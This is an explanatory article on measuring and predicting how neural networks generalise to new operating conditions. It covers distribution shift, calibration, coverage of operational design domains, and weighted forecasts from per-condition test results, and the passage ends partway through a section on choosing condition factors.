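# Measuring how well a neural network generalises, to predict its performance in unseen operating conditions

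## What is to be predicted, and how a prediction is scored

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its developers give it inputs with the correct answers, called labels, such as photographs with the name of the object in each. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. The developers then test the network on examples they held back from training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy, the figure people usually quote for how good a network is.

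A network's operating conditions are the circumstances in which it is used. They often differ from those in which its data were collected, as when the network is used in another city, in another hospital or on a machine under a heavier load. Condition factors describe these circumstances. Each factor is one property with its possible values, such as light (day, dusk, night), weather, load or site. Engineers may also specify a system's operational design domain, which is the whole set of conditions in which it should work. Some of those conditions will usually be missing from the data, and labelling new data for each is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore proposed many measures to predict, without a full test, how well a trained network will perform in them.

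### Why the held-out score is not enough

Developers usually split one collection of data at random, so the held-out and training examples come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. Accuracy on the held-out examples is a good estimate of the network's average accuracy over that distribution. But this average depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If new conditions change those frequencies or bring inputs that never occurred before, the average can change even if the network stays the same. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the held-out estimate is no longer valid once the distribution shifts.

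*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how a self-driving car company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine, and that test score was a good estimate of its performance on rendered roads. But it failed disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture.

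### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. What a shift does to accuracy depends on which part of the distribution moves, and an invented greengrocer makes this easy to see. A network sorts photographs of peaches into good and spoiled. It has learned a crude rule: a peach with a brown spot is spoiled, any other peach is good. In the shop that supplied the training data, 1,000 peaches divide like this:

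| | Brown spot | No spot |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 810 |
| Spoiled | 90 | 10 |

The network is right about the 810 and about the 90 spoiled peaches with spots, so its held-out accuracy is 90%.

Let $x$ be the input (the photograph) and $y$ the correct answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the common distribution shifts as changes to one factor while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

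In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A second shop's peaches arrive over a bad road, and bruising leaves half of them with brown spots. A spotted peach is still spoiled half the time, and an unspotted one is still almost always good. The network correctly classifies about 50% of the spotted peaches and about 99% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is about 74%.

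In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose mould has got into the orchard that supplies a third shop, so half of the shop's peaches are spoiled. Nine in ten spoiled peaches still have a spot, and so does one in ten good ones. The network still classifies 90% of each group correctly, so its accuracy stays at 90%.

In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. A fourth shop sells to a jam maker who accepts brown spots, so every spotted peach now counts as good. The mix of photographs is the same as in the first shop. Accuracy falls to 81% because the network is wrong about all 180 spotted peaches.

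With both the bad road and the mould, exactly half of the new shop's photographs show a spot. Someone who has the network, the first shop's labelled data and any number of unlabelled photographs from the new shop cannot tell which has happened, yet the right prediction is 74% in one case and 90% in the other. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, if the classifier may be any function, its accuracy in the new conditions can be worked out only when the assumptions about the shift, the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled distribution together leave a single possible $p(y \mid x)$. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. The jam maker's shop is worse still, because its photographs give no sign that anything has changed.

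So every prediction from unlabelled data relies on an assumption, stated or not. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common one is covariate shift. The direction of causation gives some indication of whether that assumption is reasonable. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift where the input causes the answer (bruises cause rot) and label shift where the answer causes the input (a disease causes its symptoms).

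In the covariate case, the formal definition that Garg and colleagues use also requires that every input in the new conditions could have turned up in the old ones. Under that requirement, one can reweight the old labelled examples to match the new mixture, which is how the 74% was obtained. If the first shop had taken all its photographs by daylight and the second had taken all its own under a yellow lamp, reweighting would not work. The relation between peach and answer would be unchanged, but the old data would contain no evidence of how the network handles yellow photographs. Operating conditions that are new in a strong sense, such as a system's first snow, tend to be like this. Often, though, the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones, with more night driving and less day driving. If the network does as well within each familiar condition as it did before, the prediction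 depends only on getting the proportions right.

### Embedding, confidence and calibration

Many measures use numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list that an inner layer produces for an input is called that input's embedding. Inputs that the network processes similarly tend to have embeddings close together, so the distance between two embeddings can roughly indicate how similar the two inputs are for that network.

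The last layer produces one score $z_j$ for each possible answer $j$, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

With a score of 2 for "good" and 0 for "spoiled", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The network's answer is the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.88.

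Whether a confidence of 0.88 deserves belief is a matter of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. As Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it, if a network gives ten answers with confidence 0.7 and seven are correct, it is calibrated at that level; a fully calibrated network passes the same test at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the size of the bins:

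$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The value depends somewhat on how many bins one chooses.

A well-calibrated network can be inaccurate, or even useless. A network that labels every peach good with confidence 0.9 has an expected calibration error of zero in the first shop, where 900 of 1,000 peaches are good, but it never detects a spoiled one. Calibration depends on both the network and the distribution. In the shop with the mould, the same network's confidence is still 0.9 but its accuracy is 50%. If a network stayed calibrated in new conditions, predicting its accuracy there would be easy, because it would equal the network's average confidence. Garg and colleagues point out that networks calibrated on their training distribution are seldom calibrated on a new one.

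### Three different questions

"How well will it generalise?" can mean at least three things, and a measure that is good for one may be useless for another.

A prediction can be about a single answer, such as whether a detector missed a particular pedestrian, or about average performance in a condition, such as the share of pedestrians it will find at night in the rain. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two and uses the term "network generalization prediction" only for the average. A forecast that 70 of 100 answers will be correct is perfect if 70 turn out correct, even if the forecaster has no idea which 70. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, typically so that the system can decline to answer, but this is not enough to predict the average, because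 a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

One can also ask which of several networks will do best in the new conditions. A developer needs to know this when ten candidates are ready and only one can go into the product. Answering requires only a ranking, not a percentage for each network, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best network is good enough to use.

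In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between tracking one network's performance across many test sets and ranking many networks on one test set. Researchers report correlations for both tasks, so published results are easy to misread. A high correlation in the first task means that the measure separates hard conditions from easy ones for that network, but it is no evidence that the measure will rank different networks correctly.

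### What a measure may use

Measures also differ in what someone must have in hand to compute them. The possible ingredients are these:

- A description of the new conditions, meaning how often each value of each condition factor will occur. This is often cheap. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a known chance of snow in Boston, for which nobody has to label an image.
- Labelled data from known conditions. At the least this is the ordinary held-out set. With labelled sets from many conditions one can go further and fit a predictor to pairs of "size of the shift" and "accuracy observed", the approach that *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) builds on.
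- The trained network, either whole, with its weights and embeddings, or only its outputs. A customer who rents access to a network may see nothing but the outputs.
- An unlabelled sample, that is, inputs from the new conditions without their correct answers.
- Other networks, whose answers one can compare with those of the network in question. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues for bringing in a large general-purpose network, on the ground that a shift biases the very predictions from which most methods take their evidence.
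- A few labels from the new conditions, which allow a direct if rough check.

In practice, the main dividing line is whether a measure needs an unlabelled sample from the new conditions, because someone must already have been there with the camera to collect it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) divides the field into work that has labelled data from the new distribution, work that has unlabelled data, and work that has none. A fair comparison between measures must consider what each one needs as input. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) add in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that, when two measures are equally precise, one may prefer the one that needs less.

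### How to score a prediction

To test a measure, researchers compute it for $n$ cases, obtain the true labels, and compare it with the observed accuracy. The cases are either different conditions for one network or different networks in one condition. Let $\hat a_i$ be the predicted accuracy and $a_i$ the observed accuracy in case $i$.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in percentage points:

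$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat a_i - a_i|$$

Many measures do not produce an accuracy at all. They produce a distance, or a score on some scale of its own, and the best one can ask is that it rise and fall with performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, accordingly judges direct estimates by their gap from the truth and all other scores by correlation. Rank correlation looks only at order. Kendall's version goes through all pairs of cases and counts +1 when the measure and the observed performance put the pair in the same order and −1 when they disagree, then averages:

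$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sign}(\hat a_i - \hat a_j)\,\text{sign}(a_i - a_j)$$

Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Both range from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relation.

The sign-error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. Over the same pairs it equals $(1-\tau)/2$, so its value lies in how Dziugaite and colleagues use it. They compare networks that differ in a single setting, such as depth, and compute the sign-error separately for each change. They report the worst figure, called the robust sign-error, since a measure can have a good average and still be wrong whenever a layer is added. They also discard pairs whose observed difference is within sampling noise, since those pairs have no true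 order to predict.

Here are two sets of invented predictions for the same three cases:

| | Observed | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 70% | 90% | 58% |
| Case 2 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Case 3 | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 points | 8 points |
| Kendall rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |
| Sign-error | | 0 | 1 |

Prediction A ranks the cases perfectly but is wrong by 20 points each time. If the cases are conditions and the system needs 75% to be safe, A would make two conditions look safe when none is. Prediction B has less than half the error but ranks every pair of cases in the wrong order. Some works instead report $R^2$, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line and is at most 1. $R^2$ does not detect A's error, because predictions that are all off by the same amount still lie exactly on a line. Subtracting 20 points would correct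 A, but the offset can only be found from labelled results, and the correction works for the next condition only if the offset is the same there.

When the purpose is to choose a network, what counts is the cost of the choice. Normalised regret expresses how much worse the chosen network is than the best one, as a share of the range from best to worst:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{chosen}}}{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{worst}}}$$

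If the candidates reach between 40% and 80% in the new conditions and the measure picks one with 78%, the regret is 2/40, or 0.05. If they all lie between 78% and 80%, picking the 78% network gives a regret of 1, although the network is again two points below the best, so it helps to know the range when interpreting the regret.

The score also depends on which quantity the choice is meant to improve. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) define regret on the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on other data. A smaller gap is better, but they warn that the network with the smallest gap may not have the highest accuracy. For example, a network with 70% accuracy in training and 65% in the new conditions has a gap of 5 points. Almost anyone would prefer a network with 99% and 85%, although its gap is 14 points.

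## How much of the operating conditions the data cover

Developers often have a description of the new conditions before they have any data from them. If they know that a car will drive at night in snow, they can search the existing data for night and for snow. Coverage measures calculate the share of the described conditions that the data cover.

Coverage of the training data shows which conditions the network had a chance to learn from, while coverage of the test data shows which conditions it has been tested in. A network may do well in a condition missing from both, but its developers will have no test results to confirm it.

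### Writing down the operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trace it to J3016, the SAE standard that defines levels of driving automation. Its definition there includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A later standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes this domain from the real conditions that a system may meet, which nobody can specify in full. Designers should bring the domain as close to those conditions as they can, and must make sure the system is off outside it. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the car definition to apply to the machine-learning component instead of the whole system.

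The written definition of a domain is mostly a list of condition factors with their permitted values. Cappi and colleagues wrote one for a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. Six ranges describe where the aircraft may be and how it may be tilted. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, measured along the track, and at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. The network receives only images, so the team also had to work out what these ranges imply for an image, such as where in the frame a runway can appear. Weather conditions also have to be translated into image properties such as brightness and contrast.

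They then narrowed the domain to fully visible runways with striped markings at the start and no other runway on the approach. They also limited it to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, their source of synthetic images, could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removed the need for this limit. Narrowing the domain to fit the data is legitimate if the system really does stay off at night. But it also lets a team raise its coverage without collecting any more images, so a coverage figure is of little use without the domain it refers to.

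### Representativeness

In its concept paper, EASA anticipates that the test data will cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (quoted in Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if each condition factor follows the distribution prescribed for it. EASA gives no numerical threshold for either.

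*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, proposes a procedure that checks representativeness first and completeness second. The group chose this order because repairing a skewed distribution means adding data, which changes the combinations present, so an earlier completeness check would have to be repeated.

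They tried the first step on two neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The data were about 1.97 million rows of aircraft states from earlier simulations. For each factor, such as the difference in altitude, an engineer writes down a target distribution. It should come from real flights if such data exist, otherwise from reference simulations, then from a physical assumption, and only then from expert judgement. The engineer then divides the factor's range into bins, usually 100 here, and checks that each contains at least one sample. If all do, the last task is to compare the target share $p_i$ of each bin with the observed share $q_i$, using two measures:

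$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad V = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}}$$

The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the second is Cramér's V. Both are zero when the shares match. The divergence rises steeply when a bin that should contain data is nearly empty. The chi-squared test, which EASA's paper mentions, is more familiar, but its statistic equals $nV^2$ and so grows with the number of samples $n$. With this much data, the test rejected a match even for the time left until the aircraft are closest, although that factor followed its target almost exactly.

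Suppose a car will do 60% of its driving by day, 10% at dusk and 30% at night, but its data are 80% day, 10% dusk and 10% night. Then $D$ is 0.16 and $V$ is 0.45. On the scales that Stefani and colleagues suggest, this $D$ is "moderate" and this $V$ is a "fail". They require both measures to be within tolerance, which is sensible because the verdict can depend on which measure is used.

Four of the eight factors in the two systems passed, but altitude difference did not. The data spanned 93% of its range and filled 90% of its bins, yet $D$ was 1.04, about twice the authors' threshold for failure. In most simulated encounters, the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height, whereas the target distribution was a broad bell curve. The authors had assumed that curve themselves, and they concede that real encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences, so the target may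 be as much at fault as the data.

For the landing dataset, Cappi and colleagues checked coverage with plots instead of thresholds. They treated the test set as representative of the domain and compared the training set with it. Runways had similar sizes and positions in both sets, and few images in either were taken from very close up. In the real footage, runways sat slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cockpit cameras were mounted. Such a comparison can reveal differences between the two sets, but not conditions missing from both.

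### Completeness and combinatorial coverage

A dataset can contain every value of every factor and still lack most of their combinations. Take three factors: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, snow) and road (city, highway). The data contain four kinds of image:

- day, clear, city
- day, rain, highway
- night, clear, highway
- dusk, snow, city

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, is the share of all possible combinations of $t$ factors that occur in the data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

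$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of $t$-factor combinations in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. In the example it comes to:

| Factors combined | Possible combinations | In the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Two | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Three | 18 | 4 | 22% |

The 21 pairs consist of 9 of light and weather, 6 of light and road, and 6 of weather and road. The missing pairs include night with snow and city with rain. Five more kinds of image would cover every pair, but covering every full combination would require all 14 missing kinds.

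The number of full combinations grows much faster with the number of factors than the number of pairs does. Ten factors with five values each have 9,765,625 full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Software testers justify checking only pairs by experience. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) reports that interactions between two, three or four components account for most software faults. Applying this to neural networks assumes that their errors follow the same pattern. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA also anticipates pairwise coverage of the domain's factors.

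One example per combination may be too few. Cheng and colleagues addressed this with k-projection coverage, in which experts weight each condition by its importance. One chooses any $k$ factors, ignores the others, and counts the examples in each remaining cell. The data reach full coverage when, for every choice of $k$ factors, each cell holds at least as many examples as its weight requires. If every weight is 1, this is equivalent to full combinatorial coverage with $t = k$. In the example, 12 of the 21 pairs occur, each only once, so no pair would be complete if each needed two images.

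The second step of Stefani and colleagues' procedure requires at least one sample in every full combination that could matter for safety, not just in every pair. Their test case is the network that advises climbing or descending. They divided its five inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, giving 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced two of the inputs, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, to a single bin each, leaving 192,000 combinations.

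Two rules then remove combinations that cannot lead to a collision or are not critical. The first is based on the aircraft's greatest vertical speed, 3,200 feet per minute, which lets it close a gap of at most 533 feet in the ten seconds before the closest approach. The authors count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so altitude differences above 633 feet need no test at ten seconds. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the rules leave 76,416 combinations.

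The existing simulations reached 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Before the authors applied the rules, the count was 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.36%, so they judged about two thirds of the combinations reached to be irrelevant. The low coverage is unsurprising because they had not designed the simulations for coverage.

The reductions deserve more suspicion than the percentage. By far the largest came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. Fixing the vertical speed is safe only if the other aircraft always flies level, as it did in the simulations. The second rule also looks weaker than the first, because two aircraft that are moving apart now can still meet later if the network gives one of them the wrong advice, which is the kind of error a test should find.

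### Comparing the training data with the conditions of use

Coverage of a whole domain takes no account of where the network is going next. A car that will drive only in the city by day needs no night-time highway. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore defined a measure that compares two datasets with each other, and Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, introduced a range of related ones. With $S$ for the training data and $T$ for the data from the new conditions, the set difference is

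$$SDCC^t(T,S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

The numerator is the number of combinations that occur in the new conditions but not in training. A value of 0 means that the training data contain every combination found in the new conditions, and 1 means that they contain none of them.

Suppose the car from the example will meet night-clear-highway, night-rain-highway and night-rain-city. These conditions contain seven different pairs. The training data include four of them but lack night with rain, night with city, and rain with city, so the set difference is 3/7, or 43%. In the opposite direction, 8 of the 12 training pairs do not occur in the new conditions, so the set difference is 67%. The first direction measures how much of the new conditions is unfamiliar, and the second measures how much of the training data is irrelevant to them. A car that will drive only in the city on clear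 days will meet no new pairs, so its set difference is 0 in the first direction, but it is 75% in the second.

### Coverage against observed performance

Experiments that compare coverage of conditions with observed performance are hard to find. In the most direct one, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 images of upright handwritten digits. They tested it on 1,000 other upright digits, then on 10,000 digits at each of six angles of rotation. They described every image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which "region" it falls in. To define the regions, they used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They reduced these numbers to two, plotted them on a plane and divided the plane into 25 squares.

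In the table, an image counts as uncovered if it contains at least one pair of factor values that the upright digits lack.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of rotated pairs absent from upright data | Share of upright pairs absent from rotated data | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | | |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
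| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy was only weakly related to the share of new pairs that were unfamiliar. That share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy dropped from 95% to 17%, and its Kendall rank correlation with the loss of accuracy over the six rotations is only 0.27. The share in the opposite direction, of upright pairs missing from the rotated data, ranks all six rotations correctly by loss of accuracy. Perhaps the rotated digits fall into fewer regions, so many of the upright pairs disappear. But this share is a risky guide in general, because it also rises when the new conditions are just a narrow selection of familiar ones, as with the car on clear days in the city.

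The last two columns are more encouraging. At every angle, the network did worse on uncovered images, so missing pairs helped identify the harder images within a condition. But they didn't predict how high the error rate would be. At 90 degrees, the network misread about four in five of the images for which it had seen every pair.

The choice of factors mattered a great deal. In early trials without the region factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit doesn't change its loop and barely changes its darkness. Another of the four factors is the digit itself, which is also the correct answer, so computing the same figure for new images would require labelling them first. With those labels, one could measure the accuracy directly.

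Cody and Freeman looked for the effect in six small public datasets. They used decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods, not neural networks, and split the data at random, so the test data included no new operating conditions. They divided the test examples into those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly, then computed the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from each group. The two shares differed in almost every case. They take this as evidence that coverage can predict error.

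Group size could explain much of this. On the cancer data, the classifiers were right on about 100 test examples and wrong on about a dozen. A group of a dozen will lack more combinations than a group of 100, whichever examples it contains. Two of the paper's findings fit this explanation. The difference grew with accuracy, and a more accurate classifier has a smaller group of errors. The difference almost disappeared only for a decision tree that was right 48% of the time, so its two groups were nearly equal in size. The paper's main proposal was to transform the features first, so that examples of different classes lie further apart. With the best of three such methods, the difference grew in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed the same in 5 and shrank in 3.

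A driving experiment comes closest to real operating conditions. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained a network to predict trajectories on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene by which of nine patterns it contained, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. If the training data contain a scene's combination of patterns $c$ times, and $n$ is the number considered sufficient, then

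$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\min(n, c)}{n} \qquad \text{competence} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{complexity})$$

Complexity is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles, the car's speed, and the number and closeness of other road users. With 500 earlier examples where 2,000 would be enough, and a complexity of 0.4, competence is (500/2,000) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15.

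Higher competence was only weakly associated with smaller errors in Boston. Its correlations with four measures of error lay between −0.087 and −0.103, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in each. The share of trajectories that ended more than two metres from the true endpoint even rose from the lowest competence scores to the middle ones. The authors suggest, as one reason, that an unfamiliar scene may still be easy. In one example, the network had a low score but correctly predicted that the car would stay still behind a stationary vehicle. These correlations are for the product of coverage and complexity, so they do not isolate the contribution of coverage.

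Two older results support collecting data where coverage is poor, but neither gives a way to predict accuracy from a coverage of 57%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which the dataset with greater coverage gave the better model. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), a classifier trained on criminal records did acceptably on a random test set but could do badly on minority groups that the data covered poorly, and adding data for those groups helped.

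### What a coverage figure leaves out

The most serious gap is that coverage can measure only the factors that somebody listed, as the rotated digits illustrate. The developers of the roadside detector trained on game-engine images could have rendered every combination of light, weather and road and reached 100% coverage, and the detector could still have failed in a real car because texture was not on the list. A missing factor usually leaves no trace, but some of the gap was visible in the driving data. Braat and colleagues found 5,457 scenes in Singapore and 1,618 in Boston that matched none of their nine patterns, including one in what looks like a car park.

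Even with the right factors, the cells are coarse. "Snow" may mean a few flakes or a blizzard, and a single image of a few flakes is enough to cover the cell. Finer bins help, but they multiply the number of combinations. Stefani and colleagues note that in software testing, a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, this corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these conditions.

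Defenders of coverage can answer that it was never meant to predict accuracy. Stefani and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and the most useful product of their method is arguably the list of combinations that no simulation has reached, each of which can become a new test. This is a convincing argument for covering the operating conditions in the test data, because if no test image shows snow at night, there is no direct evidence of how the network performs there, however good its average. The argument is less convincing for training data, since networks often handle combinations missing from their training data. At 15 degrees, the digit network still classified 81% of the uncovered images correctly.

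Coverage also ignores frequency. It counts a combination that occurs every day and one that occurs once a decade as one cell each. The average performance of a system depends on exactly this difference. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the probability that a trained model $f$ fails as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\,\Pr(x)$$

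where $y$ is the correct answer to the input $x$, and the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each error thus counts in proportion to how often its input occurs. Pai regards a careful account of $\Pr(x)$ as a key requirement when defining an operational design domain.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) offers a way to write such an account and explains why it is needed, using the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. The network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both test sets cover both animals, and both testers have worked correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the network would be right about 90.7% of the time. He concludes that combinatorial test sets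 give no valid estimate of quality without information about how often each case occurs.

A realistic domain has too many combinations of conditions for anyone to assign each one a probability by hand. Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic trains, asks the engineer only for the probability of each factor's values and for a formula wherever factors depend on each other, as temperature does on season. An algorithm then computes the joint distribution. The formulas are needed because the separate probabilities do not determine how often conditions occur together. If 30% of driving is at night and 10% is in snow, snow at night could make up anything from 0% to 10% of the total, and would make up 3% if the two were independent. The engineer can use the joint distribution to draw representative test cases, check the balance of the training data, or reweight existing test results.

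Coverage still matters when the test data are representative, because a representative sample can miss rare combinations of conditions. If a combination makes up one in a thousand of the cases met in use, a representative test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing it, and that combination may be the dangerous one. EASA therefore has good reason to ask for both representativeness and completeness.

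The estimated probabilities of the conditions may also be wrong. In the cats and dogs example, an error of 10 percentage points in the share of dogs changes the predicted accuracy by only 1 point, because the network is almost as accurate on dogs as on cats. For a network that is right 95% of the time on clear roads and 40% of the time in snow, the same error in the share of snow would change the prediction by 5.5 points. The effect of such an error therefore depends on how much the accuracy differs between conditions, which has to be measured on labelled data.

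## Predicting performance from results in each condition

The calculation behind the 90.7% forecast for Germany's cats and dogs also works for night driving or snow, if someone has measured the network's results separately in each condition. O'Brien and colleagues developed it into a method that forecasts performance in new operating conditions. The method uses labelled results from the conditions already tested and a description of the new mix of conditions.

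### The weighted sum

Every test example has a loss, which for a pedestrian detector is 1 if it misses the pedestrian and 0 if it finds them. The first step is to sort the test examples by condition and compute the average loss in each condition $c$:

$$g(c) = \frac{\text{sum of the losses in } c}{\text{number of test examples in } c}$$

The second step is to find $p(c)$, the share of cases in use that will fall under $c$. The forecast is the weighted sum

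$$\hat L = \sum_c p(c)\,g(c)$$

For a pedestrian detector, $1 - \hat L$ is the predicted recall, the share of pedestrians it will find. Here is an invented example:

| Condition | Recall in testing | Share in testing | Share in use | Share in use, with fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.80 | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Dusk | 0.60 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Night | 0.40 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Fog | untested | 0% | 0% | 10% |
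| Overall recall | | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The detector finds 73% of pedestrians in the test. It will be used in less daylight and more darkness, so the forecast multiplies the share of pedestrians expected in each lighting condition by the detection rate in that condition. The sum is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.58, or 58%.

In the last column, a tenth of the cases move from night to fog, for which there are no results. O'Brien and colleagues give untested conditions the worst possible loss, which here means a recall of zero, and the forecast falls to 0.54. If the detector found everyone in fog, overall recall would be 0.64, so the true value lies between these two figures as long as the other entries are right. Leaving fog out and rescaling the remaining shares gives 0.60, but this assumes without evidence that fog is no harder than the average of the other conditions. It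 is safer to forecast too low when a mistake can injure someone.

### A simulation in which every condition has results

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019), O'Brien, Goble and colleagues first tried the weighted sum on a simulated robot. The robot has 100 seconds to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crosses its path. A small network moves it five inches forwards or backwards each second. Three factors describe a run: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal.

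The researchers divided each factor's range into ten parts, which gave 1,000 cells, and ran 100,000 simulations spread evenly over them. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of runs, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. Because they recorded the share of each outcome in each cell, they could forecast collisions separately from harmless failures.

They then forecast the results for four new mixtures of runs. One had only near goals, another had only far goals, and the other two had mostly slow obstacles and mostly far goals. When they ran 100,000 simulations of each mixture, every forecast was within 2 percentage points of the observed share.

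The forecasts were less accurate for the two mixtures with slow obstacles, and the slowest cells probably explain part of this. Speeds in those cells were spread evenly between 0 and 1 inch per second in testing, but in the new mixtures speeds followed a bell curve, with negative speeds set to zero. By the curve's formula, the obstacle never moved in about two fifths of the runs in the slowest cells. Harmless failures occurred only at speeds up to 0.8 inches per second, so the average loss from testing was probably too low for these runs. The paper recommends finer cells.

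These conditions were nearly ideal for the method because the three factors covered everything that affected the outcome, apart from some simulated sensor noise, and every cell had test results. The paper states both as assumptions, and neither is likely to hold on a real road.

### Choosing the factors

Because a long list of factors leaves most conditions without test results, O'Brien and colleagues keep only the few factors that are most informative about the network's errors. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing a factor's value reduces uncertainty about the loss:

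$$I(L;C) = \sum_{\ell,\,c} p(\ell,c)\,\ln\frac{p(\ell,c)}{p(\ell)\,p(c)}$$

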